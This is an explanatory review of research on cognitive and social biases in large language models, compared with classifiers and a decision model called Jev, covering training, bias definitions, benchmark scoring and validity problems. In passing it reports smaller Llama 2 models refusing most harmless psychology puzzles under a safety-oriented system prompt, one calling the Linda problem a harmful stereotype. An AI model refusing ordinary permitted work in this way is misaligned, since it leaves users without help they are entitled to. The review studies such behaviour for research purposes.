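# Biases and irrationalities in large language models compared with other AI systems

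## What counts as a bias, and which AI systems are compared

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Some of the errors in their answers follow a pattern. An irrelevant number in a question can pull an estimate towards it, reordering the options can change which one the model picks, and a judgement about a person can shift when only their gender or race changes. Psychologists have documented similar patterns in people since the 1970s, and computer scientists have found some of them in older kinds of AI. Whether LLMs are more prone to such errors than the older systems depends on the task and on what counts as the right answer.

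### How an LLM arrives at an answer

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model is given "so long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks something other than the most likely token.

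Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. After a wrong prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the right word more likely. The network learns prejudices the same way it learns facts. A network that learns to complete a sentence about the square root of 4 with "2" will also learn to continue "The professor said that" with "he", if its training text usually does.

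A network at this stage is bad at following requests. When users asked an early GPT model to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued with an English sentence about the dog crossing the road. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, people (or another LLM) choose the better of two responses, and further training makes the chosen one more likely. The chosen response can still be wrong. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a training example in which the preferred answer makes a false claim about ketchup.

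The last stage rewards the network for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. This stage produces reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation when a model is used. One pretrained network can also be developed into several finished models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the Olmo 3 family, which splits after its shared early training into an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. A bias in one version does not necessarily appear in the other.

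A finished model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The text it receives varies, and the network computes each next word from all of that text. This includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that developers place ahead of the user's question and that the user doesn't see. Claude's runs to thousands of tokens. The network has no separate channel for relevant information, so a stray number or a hint of the user's opinion enters the same calculation as the facts. Training can teach the network to give such details little weight, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

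Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found that the system prompt affected whether the two smaller versions of Meta's Llama 2 would answer psychology puzzles. With the default prompt, a paragraph asking for helpful, safe and unbiased answers, the models refused most of the puzzles. They answered once the researchers deleted the prompt.

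### Bias, noise and the standards behind them

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) defines bias as "deviation from a standard", so the same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, if developers train a self-driving car only on the streets of Pittsburgh, its model of the road may be unbiased by the standard of Pittsburgh driving. But if they intend the car to drive throughout the United States, the model is biased by the standard of the whole country, even though the learning algorithm was neutral.

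Deviation from a standard still mixes two things. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and someone puts the question to a model many times. If the answers cluster around 120, the model has a bias of 20: its errors lean the same way. If they scatter between 80 and 120 and average 100, it has no bias but a good deal of noise, which is variation between answers to the same question that nothing in the question explains. For numerical answers the two add up exactly:

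mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here the bias is the average answer minus the right one, and the variance measures the noise. LLMs are noisy because they draw words at random, and *MARO* (2026) notes that their outputs vary between runs even under settings meant to be deterministic. A single wrong answer therefore cannot establish a bias. Bias is also not always a defect, since statisticians sometimes choose a biased estimator because it varies less on small samples.

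Research on bias in LLMs deals mostly with two kinds. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of good judgement or choice, usually one that psychologists first documented in people. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) traces the idea to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 work. A social bias is a systematic difference in how a system describes or treats social groups. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, make the same distinction and note that much of the research is on social bias.

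A shift in the answer is not yet a bias. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, complain that studies in language technology often confuse the two and overlook the useful side of the effects that psychologists describe. If the asking price of a house moves an estimate of its value, the price may be evidence. If a number from a spinning wheel moves the estimate, it is not. Only a normative standard, a rule for what the right or consistent answers would be, can separate the cases. Tests of LLMs rely mainly on five:

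- The probability rules require, among other things, that two events together never be likelier than either one alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A).
- Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence E should move belief in a hypothesis H: P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).
- Expected utility ranks each option by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the right choice is the option with the highest total.
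- Equivalent questions, which differ only in wording, order or some other detail without bearing on the matter, should get the same answer.
- Equal treatment requires that a system serve social groups equally well, for instance by making errors about each at the same rate.

*CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive biases in LLMs, builds on Bayes' rule, expected utility and the equivalence of questions. Some standards for bias are more settled than others. Bayes' rule is a theorem, but equal treatment involves a choice of values, and sometimes that choice is unavoidable. If the law forbids lenders to use a fact about applicants that helps predict repayment, a system that uses the fact is biased by the legal standard, and one that ignores it is biased by the statistical standard. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found no unified definition of a rational agent in their 2023 survey, *(Ir)rationality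 in AI*. For their 2024 experiment, they defined rationality narrowly as reasoning by the rules of logic and probability.

### The earlier systems

AI researchers built many other kinds of system before LLMs, and most are still in use. ELIZA, a program from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by rewriting the user's sentences according to fixed patterns. Systems built on explicit symbols and rules dominated the field from about 1965 to the early 1990s. Statistical methods then took over, and until 2019 the usual way to solve a language problem was to label examples and train a classifier for that one task, as Jurafsky and Martin recount.

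| System | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | Input that fits conditions a programmer wrote | The response that the matching rule prescribes |
| Planner | A starting state, a goal, and the permitted actions with their effects | A sequence of actions that reaches the goal |
| Statistical classifier | A fixed list of facts about one case | A category or a probability |
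| Word embedding | A large body of text | A list of numbers for each word, with similar words close together |
| Translation network | A sentence in one language | A sentence in another |
| Recommender | Records of what people viewed, bought or rated | A ranked list of items for one person |
| Bandit algorithm | The rewards from its past choices among a few options | The next choice |

The line between these systems and LLMs is not sharp everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, for machine translation.

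What a system takes in limits the biases it can have. A simple credit-scoring formula is a statistical classifier, and it might read:

score = w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × missed payments + w₃ × years at current address

The lender compares the score with a cut-off. The formula doesn't use the applicant's flat number, so that number can't affect the score. The order of the questions on the form doesn't affect it either, because each answer is entered as its own variable. If the lender pastes the same application into an LLM as text, the input includes both the flat number and the order of the answers.

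That immunity comes from a narrow input and does not extend to the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which the formula learns from past loans. If the records reflect years of worse treatment for one group, the formula can learn to score that group lower, even without a field for group membership, because an address or an occupation may stand in for it. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* cites the well-known case of programs that predict whether a convicted person will offend again. Their promoters presented them as more objective than people, but they appear to show systematic racial bias.

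### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Studies of LLM bias set the model beside people, beside older LLMs, or beside another kind of AI system. Each answers a different question.

In a 2024 experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compared language models with people by giving seven models twelve tasks from cognitive psychology, ten times each. One task was the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically engaged woman and often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk, which violates the rules of probability. The researchers classified each answer as correct or incorrect, and as human-like or not. A wrong answer counted as human-like only if it was the mistake that psychologists had designed the task to bring out.

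| Model | Correct, with sound reasoning | Wrong in the typical human way | Wrong in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 8.3% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 70b | 15.0% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 13b | 5.0% | 3.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 2 7b | 2.5% | 16.7% | 60.8% |

The remaining responses were correct answers with faulty reasoning, or no answer. All seven models made the typical human mistake less often than other mistakes. Google's Bard gave reasoning for turning over two letters but then named only one. The smallest Llama 2 model gave reasoning in which switching doors would win a game and staying would lose it, but concluded that the choice made no difference. The largest Llama 2 model gave no answer 41.7% of the time, and one of its responses objected to the Linda problem as a harmful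 stereotype. Rewording three of the puzzles makes them easier for people, but it helped the models on only one. A single model also often answered the same task correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

Some researchers argue that such tests, which were designed for people, may pick up superficial differences between people and machines and miss the machine's underlying ability. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reply that tasks for humans suit LLMs because LLMs exist to produce human-like language. Their study took its human results from published literature rather than testing participants itself, which limits the comparison. Newer models have long since replaced the seven it tested, so its percentages are out of date.

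More recent comparisons with people show why likeness to humans is a poor measure of bias. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six newer models each reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 bias effects from a human sample. Some of the differences were improvements. For example, all the models chose the best strategy for betting on two outcomes, which is to bet on the more frequent one every time, compared with 30% of the people. Other differences were new errors. People tend to stick with a plan because they have already paid for it (the sunk cost effect), whereas five of the six models were less likely to stick with a plan if they had paid for it. This is still a bias, because money already spent should not affect the decision.

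Researchers compare new LLMs with old ones to measure progress. Avena and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, in which errors on cognitive tests fell as the models grew, until GPT-4 passed 90% accuracy. The choice of tasks matters a good deal, since GPT-4 reached 81% in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's experiment, which used other tasks and counted every correct final answer. When Avena and colleagues repeated classic tests on the commercial models of early 2026, the old bias-related errors had gone. But many of these puzzles have been in print for decades, and when the researchers rewrote well-known probability paradoxes with new stories, average performance fell by more than 20%. This suggests that part of the progress was recall.

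Researchers can only tell whether LLM biases are as strong as those of earlier systems by giving an LLM and another AI system the same task and scoring both with the same measure. Comparing an LLM with people or with its predecessor is not enough, because it could make fewer errors than either and still make more than a plain classifier. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports a direct comparison, in which traditional classifiers showed less bias than LLMs on six prediction tasks. Such tests are easiest when both systems can use the same material, such as a table of loan applicants that can also be written out as text. They are harder to arrange for a puzzle presented in a misleading story, because a person has to restate the puzzle in a form that a planner or formula can use, and the restatement usually removes the misleading part.

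## How tests of bias are built and scored

Most tests of cognitive bias in LLMs use paired prompts, two versions of a question that differ only in a feature that should not change the answer, or should change it by a known amount. A researcher picks a bias, writes a template meant to elicit it, fills in the template in many ways, collects the model's answers to both versions and scores the difference. Some of the choices made in these steps determine whether the model looks biased.

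### From one bias to thousands of questions

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests of 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. They started from a chart of 188 cognitive biases and ranked them by how many management publications mention each one. They dropped three they could not see how to test in an LLM and two that duplicated others, then kept the 30 most discussed.

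The test for each bias has a control template and a treatment template. In the anchoring test, the control version describes a manager who has to allocate a resource and asks what share to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage, such as 87%. That percentage is chosen at random, so it carries no information about the right allocation.

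OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the details of the tests, including 200 scenarios. Each scenario is about a particular kind of manager in a particular industry, such as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to promote a new service. With 30 biases and five tests for each combination of scenario and bias, there were 30,000 tests in total. The researchers checked 300 of them by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

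Each model answered the two versions in separate calls, so it could not see its first answer when it gave the second. It could reason before choosing, and another call to the same model then extracted the chosen option. The researchers set the temperature to zero and collected one answer to each version.

### Turning two answers into a score

Malberg and colleagues score every pair of answers with one formula:

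m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the answer to the control version and a₂ the answer to the treatment version. The values y₁ and y₂ are reference points for measuring the answers, and they drop out of the formula in most of the tests. The factor k is +1 or −1 and keeps the sign consistent when the order of the options varies. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answer moved in the direction typical of people.

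The marketing manager example can be scored by assuming that both reference points are 90%, the option nearest to the anchor of 87%. If a model allocates 40% in the control version and 60% in the treatment version, its answers are 50 and 30 percentage points from the reference point. With k = 1, the score is (50 − 30) / 50 = 0.4, so the model moved 40% of the way to the reference point. The score would be 0 if the model had allocated 40% both times, and (50 − 70) / 70 ≈ −0.29 if it had dropped to 20% in the treatment version.

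Because the formula divides by the larger distance, the starting point matters a good deal. A model that moves from 80% to 90% shifts by a single option and still gets the maximum score, (10 − 0) / 10 = 1. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reused some of the same tests but divided by the length of the scale:

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

The answers are option numbers and n is the number of options, here 11. By this formula, the move from 40% to 60% scores 0.2 and the move from 80% to 90% scores 0.1, so the two formulas differ on which move shows more bias.

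Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picks options at random. Its average score was close to zero because its shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. But the average of its absolute scores was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the LLMs. By that measure, the random program would be the most biased system in the study, even though its choices are only noise. The signed averages are better evidence of bias. Across the 20 models, they were 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing, too large to come from noise alone with 1,000 tests per bias. Two biases had strongly negative averages, including status quo bias, where the models tended to prefer change.

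The sign of a score can also mislead. Kraishan gave 30 of the tests, five for each of six biases, to seven newer models and sampled each version ten times. Anchoring appeared in all seven models, with a mean score of 0.163. Framing scored −0.336, the reverse of the human pattern, and Kraishan suggests that training may have pushed the models past neutrality.

The reversal may simply come from a difference in the scoring formulas. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, yet reports using the benchmark's k as specified. If nothing else corrected for this, the same pair of answers would get opposite signs whenever the reference points are zero. In the framing test, the control version has the favourable wording, so a model that rates it higher, as people do, would score above zero by the first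 formula and below zero by the second. The formulas alone don't show whether this happened, but the reversal needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Counting biased answers instead

Knipper and colleagues, in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested fewer biases on many more models. They worked with psychologists on 220 scenario templates for eight biases, filled in each template 25 ways, and wrote each version at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts. They ran the prompts on 45 models, 20 of them at several temperatures, and collected more than 2.8 million responses.

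Each item has an answer that counts as biased, and their score is based on how often the model gives that answer, not on a shift between two versions. In an example for framing, the user must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%.

The share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ran from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. An answer counts as biased if it is the one a biased person would typically give, whatever caused it. A model may pick the second surgeon because it got the subtraction wrong or because it tends to pick the last option, and without a control version researchers can't distinguish these causes from the bias being tested.

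The percentage also needs to be compared with chance. If one of two options counts as biased, random guessing gives the biased answer 50% of the time. If one of three does, the figure is 33%. In an example for interpretation bias, people start laughing as the user enters a room, and the model has to classify this as good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so guessing gives 67%. Knipper and colleagues report no baseline for their own mix of items. The 57.3% at the top of the range may therefore be no higher than guessing would produce, while 17.8% is well below what guessing would produce on items like these.

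| Share of biased answers | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (estimating from a number just mentioned) | 27.9% | 21.4% | 43.7% |
| Availability (judging likelihood by a vivid example) | 1.8% | 3.7% | 35.5% |
| Confirmation (favouring what one already believes) | 2.8% | 0.8% | 59.7% |
| Framing (preferring the better-sounding description) | 5.9% | 19.0% | 70.4% |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 34.4% | 10.6% | 54.1% |
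| Prospect theory (weighing losses above equal gains) | 19.4% | 24.8% | 59.0% |
| Representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type) | 28.1% | 47.3% | 57.2% |
| Interpretation (reading meaning into an ambiguous event) | 22.1% | 15.3% | 78.9% |
| Average | 17.8% | 17.9% | 57.3% |

The averages for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 are almost the same, but GPT-4.1 gave three times as many biased answers as o4-mini on framing and a third as many on overattribution. The averages would therefore be of little help to someone choosing between the two models to screen job candidates.

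### The same kind of test on a decision model

Both benchmarks have to extract the model's choice from text it wrote. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, writes no text. It reads a description of a situation and a question with fixed options, as an LLM can, and returns a probability for each option, as a statistical classifier does. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) sent it 346,009 requests for less than ten dollars.

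Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested whether Jev also has the biases of fast human thinking. They collected 41,500 responses between 30 September and 5 October 2026. For most of the biases, they used both the problem from the original psychological study and an adapted version, and presented the options in both orders.

Most of their questions asked Jev to choose between options. Jev then names the option with the highest probability and reports a confidence, which it calculates from that probability p and the number of options n:

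confidence = (n × p − 1) / (n − 1)

With two options, a probability of 50% gives a confidence of 0 and a probability of 90% gives 80%.

The conjunction test adapts the Linda problem and relies on the same probability rule. Jev has to judge whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. It answered the original problem correctly in all 500 responses, but got the adapted version wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Reversing the order of the options shifted the probabilities slightly but never changed the choice.

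To find out whether the result on the adapted problem was a fluke, the researchers wrote 30 more problems that varied in subject, wording, grammatical quality and language. Jev answered each one 500 times and broke the rule in 53.96% of the 15,000 responses. It was right every time on eleven of the problems and wrong every time on nine, so it was not guessing, even though its overall accuracy was close to chance. Order mattered more here than in the first experiment. Jev was right 52.29% of the time when the single event came first and 39.79% when the conjunction did, and on two problems changing only the order took its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

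The framing test offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, and describes the outcomes as either gains or losses. In the classic study with people, the share who chose the certain option fell from 72% to 22% when the outcomes were described as losses instead of gains. Jev's share fell from 100% to 97%, but the probability it assigned to the gamble changed more. On the original problem, the loss wording raised that probability by an average of 34.31 percentage points. On the adapted problem, the loss wording lowered it by 10.67 points, although Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses.

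A test that recorded only Jev's choices, and not its probabilities, would have found almost no framing effect. Missing the effect matters in practice because software often acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if Jev assigns at least 80% to that option. A drop from 83% to 77% sends the customer to a human, even though Jev's preferred answer has not changed.

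The remaining tests mostly followed this pattern of good choices and less stable numbers.

| Test | Choices | Probabilities and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nine short problems with a tempting wrong answer | Correct in all 4,500 responses | The correct option averaged over 90% on every problem |
| Sunk cost: investing more in a bad project | Refused in all 2,000 responses | Earlier spending raised the probability of investing from 1% to 6–7% (original) and from 0% to about 9% (adapted) |
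| Zero risk: removing one risk entirely or reducing total harm by more (adapted version) | Chose the larger reduction in 82.6% of responses | The larger reduction averaged 66.8% when listed second and 53.0% when listed first |
| Anchoring: a prison sentence after an irrelevant dice roll | Not applicable | The average sentence rose from 6.25 months after a roll of 3 to 6.55 after a roll of 9 |
| Price offered to a car buyer, with 125 names from six groups | Not applicable | The largest reliable difference between groups was $12.30, on a scale spanning $2,145 |

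The anchoring effect was reliable but small. In the experiment the researchers based their test on, legal professionals gave sentences about two and a half months longer after the higher number. In the adapted zero-risk problem, the order of the programmes had the largest effect on choices. Jev picked the larger reduction 99.6% of the time when the zero-risk programme came first and 65.6% when it came second.

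Five hundred responses to one prompt give a precise estimate of how Jev responds to that prompt, but little evidence of how it responds to similar problems. In the follow-up on conjunctions, for example, a researcher who had happened to pick one of the eleven easy problems would have reported perfect accuracy. The other tests mostly use one original and one adapted scenario, with no similar follow-up. The researchers also tested only Jev, so the results cannot show whether an LLM would do better or worse.

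### Threats to validity

The three studies deal differently with the main ways in which such a test can go wrong.

| Problem | Malberg and colleagues | Knipper and colleagues | Imperatrice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised test items | Put standard designs into new scenarios | Wrote new scenarios with psychologists | Compared original and adapted problems |
| Forced choice | Let the model reason first, and counted failures to choose | Accepted free text, and treated unrelated answers as not biased | Allowed only fixed options, but recorded the probability of each |
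| Option order | Reversed the options in a random half of the tests | Describe no control | Tested both orders of every choice |
| No agreed right answer | Measured the shift between two versions | Marked certain answers in advance as biased | Mostly used problems with a clear rule |
| Unlike biases in one score | Reported each bias, and an unsigned average | Reported each bias, and an average | Reported no overall score |

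**Memorised items.** The drop in performance on rewritten probability paradoxes already suggested that models pass some classic tests by recall. Jev's results on the two conjunction problems also look like recall, though Imperatrice and colleagues do not claim this. In their follow-up, Jev also got a perfect score on eleven of the 30 new problems, which it can hardly have memorised, so the wording of the original may simply suit Jev. Deußer and colleagues had similar trouble ruling out recall on a test of general knowledge, because their checks excluded shallow memorisation but not memorised pairs of questions and answers.

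Proof of memorisation is rare because companies seldom disclose their training data (*Deflating Deflationism*, 2025), but researchers can test for it indirectly. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) describes asking a model to reproduce a questionnaire item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number, or to fill in a missing keyword. GPT-4o could recognise an item from a well-known personality test and identify the trait it measured.

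Rewording an item only helps if a model has memorized the exact words. If the model has picked up the knowledge in a more scattered form, researchers need new material, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). New material can also end up in training data once it is published. Malberg and colleagues put their tests online and asked that nobody train on them, but they cannot enforce this. Kraishan's study and *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) both drew on those tests about two years later, when newer models could have been trained on them.

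A model can also have learned what result an experiment is supposed to produce. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) separated this from memory of the test items by varying whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the task was the textbook one or an invented equivalent. One experiment was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials on the textbook task and 39.2% on the invented one. In some responses it stated the correct answer and then overrode it. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case. Bose notes that the word "conformity" in the prompt may have worked as an instruction, so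 the result does not prove that the model recognised the study, but it does show that a test prompt should not name what is being tested.

A model that must pick one of the listed options cannot say that the question is badly posed. The smallest Llama model in the study by Malberg and colleagues failed to choose in 33% of tests, and it also had a surprisingly low average bias, which the researchers doubt is due to good reasoning. Free-text answers avoid the problem of forced choice, but they can be scored wrongly. Knipper and colleagues extracted answers with a program that looks for the wording of each option and for positive or negative words nearby, and it can misread a response that discusses several options. They also counted unrelated answers as not biased, which makes a model that gives such answers look more resistant to bias than it is.

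Jev also has to answer within its options, but its probabilities show when no option clearly leads. In the anchoring test, its average confidence never exceeded 17.6%, so the "sentence" of six and a half months is an average over options that Jev barely distinguished. TypeSafe's documentation warns against reading exact values from such scores.

Malberg and colleagues reversed the options in half of their tests, which removes the effect of order from the average but not from individual answers. Testing each item in both orders reveals that effect. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) adds a control by also repeating the question in the same order. The models lost substantially more of their correct answers when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated, so noise does not account for the loss.

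Some tests count an answer as biased though no rule makes it wrong. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and the other dress trousers, and the model has to say who the therapist is. The test counts choosing the person in dress trousers as biased, on the grounds that either is equally likely to be the therapist. But if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the clothes are evidence, and the supposedly biased answer is more probable by Bayes' rule. Someone may still object to the stereotyping on grounds of equal treatment, which is a separate objection. Representativeness was among the biases with the most "biased" answers, and items like this one may be part of the reason.

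The paired design only partly solves this problem. In the study by Malberg and colleagues, information bias, the wish for information that could not change a decision, had the highest average score of any bias, at 0.54. In one version of the test, they ask the model how confident it is in a plan, and in the other, whether it needs more information. A model that reports both confidence and a need for more information is scored as biased, although the test does not establish that the information would be useless. Similarly, their test for risk compensation counts a model as biased if it takes a risk more readily after a new regulation has reduced that risk, even though doing so can be sensible.

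Even the anchoring test is open to dispute, since the prompt does not identify the number as random. Bose found no anchoring on known facts and almost complete anchoring on invented quantities. A biased model would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible model if the anchor were its only clue.

One remedy is to use only tasks whose answers researchers can calculate, as the *CogBias* benchmark does. Another is to check a model's answers against each other. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether a decision model's probabilities obey the axioms of probability. Researchers don't need to know the true answer for this kind of check, because probabilities that break the axioms must include an error. Jev's failures on the conjunction problems are solid evidence for the same reason, because the answer was wrong whatever the facts about the person in the story.

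**Aggregate scores.** An average over many biases combines these doubtful cases with the clear ones. It also depends on which biases the researchers included, and in the collection by Malberg and colleagues those range from anchoring to stereotypes about religious groups. A score can be stable across runs and still not measure what its name suggests, a problem that *BiAxisBias* (2026) discusses for social bias. Imperatrice and colleagues declined to compute an overall figure because their tasks have different standards and kinds of answer. Bose planned a single score for how closely a model reproduces human results but dropped it after collecting the data. Conformity appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, anchoring depended on what the model already knew, and the sunk cost effect never appeared, so a single score would have hidden the main result.

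## Anchoring, framing, status quo bias and agreement with the user

A model's answer can change because of a number in the prompt, different wording, a label marking one option as the current one, or the user's opinion. The change is an error if the cue carries no information about the right answer. Otherwise, ignoring the cue may be a mistake.

### When a number deserves attention

How far a number should move an estimate depends on how reliable its source is and on how unsure the model was to begin with. When the model's own estimate and the source have independent errors that lean neither way, the best combination is:

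best estimate = w × source + (1 − w) × own estimate, with w = V(own) / (V(own) + V(source))

Here V is the variance of each one's errors. A random number effectively has infinite variance, so its weight w is 0. If the model already has the correct answer, its own variance is 0, so w is again 0. A model can therefore resist an anchor either by discounting an unreliable source or by already having the correct answer.

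Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measures the weight with a log anchoring index. The model answers the same question once with a high anchor and once with a low one:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the true value is 1,000, anchors that are too high and too low by a factor of 1.5 are 1,500 and 667. If the model estimates 1,100 after the high anchor and 950 after the low one, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimates is 0.147 and that of the ratio of the anchors is 0.810. The index is the first divided by the second, or about 0.18. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to them. If the model averages the anchor with its own estimate on a logarithmic scale, the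 index equals w, the weight it gives the anchor.

The index is sensitive to noise. These two anchors differ by a factor of only 2.25, so if a model's estimates happen to differ by a factor of two between calls, the index is about 0.86 or −0.86 even without anchoring. Averaging over many questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Current models and random numbers

Jhang tested five models on five biases and published the plan on 22 October 2026, before collecting the main data. Three of the models are commercial: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, have public weights. Gemini was tested at both low and high reasoning effort, which made six configurations. Each configuration answered 3,218 prompts in separate calls, plus some repeats. Half of the prompts asked for a single number and half for five estimates with weights.

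The anchoring experiment used 50 factual questions. In one version, the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator, and the model first had to judge whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor. In the other, the same number came from a "reliable reference source". The table gives the average index for single-number answers, with 95% intervals. The last column gives the share of 20 pilot estimates, made without an anchor, in which the model already knew the true value.

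| Model | Index, random number | Index, "reliable" source | Truth already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | 80% |
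| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | 15% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 gave almost no weight to a random number, but a weight of nearly half to a number from a supposedly reliable source. These models knew most of the answers in the pilot, and the "reliable" source was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so trusting it made their estimates worse. The same weighting would be good judgement in a model that didn't know the answers. Gemini at high effort ignored both kinds of anchor, which is sensible if it was sure of the answers.

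These results do not show that anchoring has disappeared. Jhang formally tested the random anchor only on Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, partly because GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini could already answer too many of the questions. Neither test found an effect, but the interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from a strong effect in the opposite direction to almost complete anchoring, so that test had little chance of detecting one. Qwen3-8B has the highest average, but its interval includes zero. The prompts also stated that the number was random. In the older benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, where the prompts do not include the anchor's origin, 20 models showed clear anchoring on average.

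Jhang cites conflicting results from other studies. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the anchor.

### Hindsight, base rates and conjunctions

Knowing an outcome can distort judgement much as an anchor does. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Jhang tested this with 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Jhang first asked the model to estimate how likely an outcome was. In another call, Jhang told the model that the outcome had happened and asked it to ignore this and estimate the likelihood from the situation alone.

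| Model | Change in estimate after learning the outcome | Further rise without the instruction to set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 points | 48.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | 54.1 |

Hindsight bias would make the averages in the first column positive, but five of the six are negative, so the models may have overcorrected. The size of the second-column values for GPT-6.1 Sol and the two open models may have more to do with how the models interpreted the question than with hindsight bias. Without the instruction, a model could take the question to be about what actually happened, and an estimate near 100% would then be correct.

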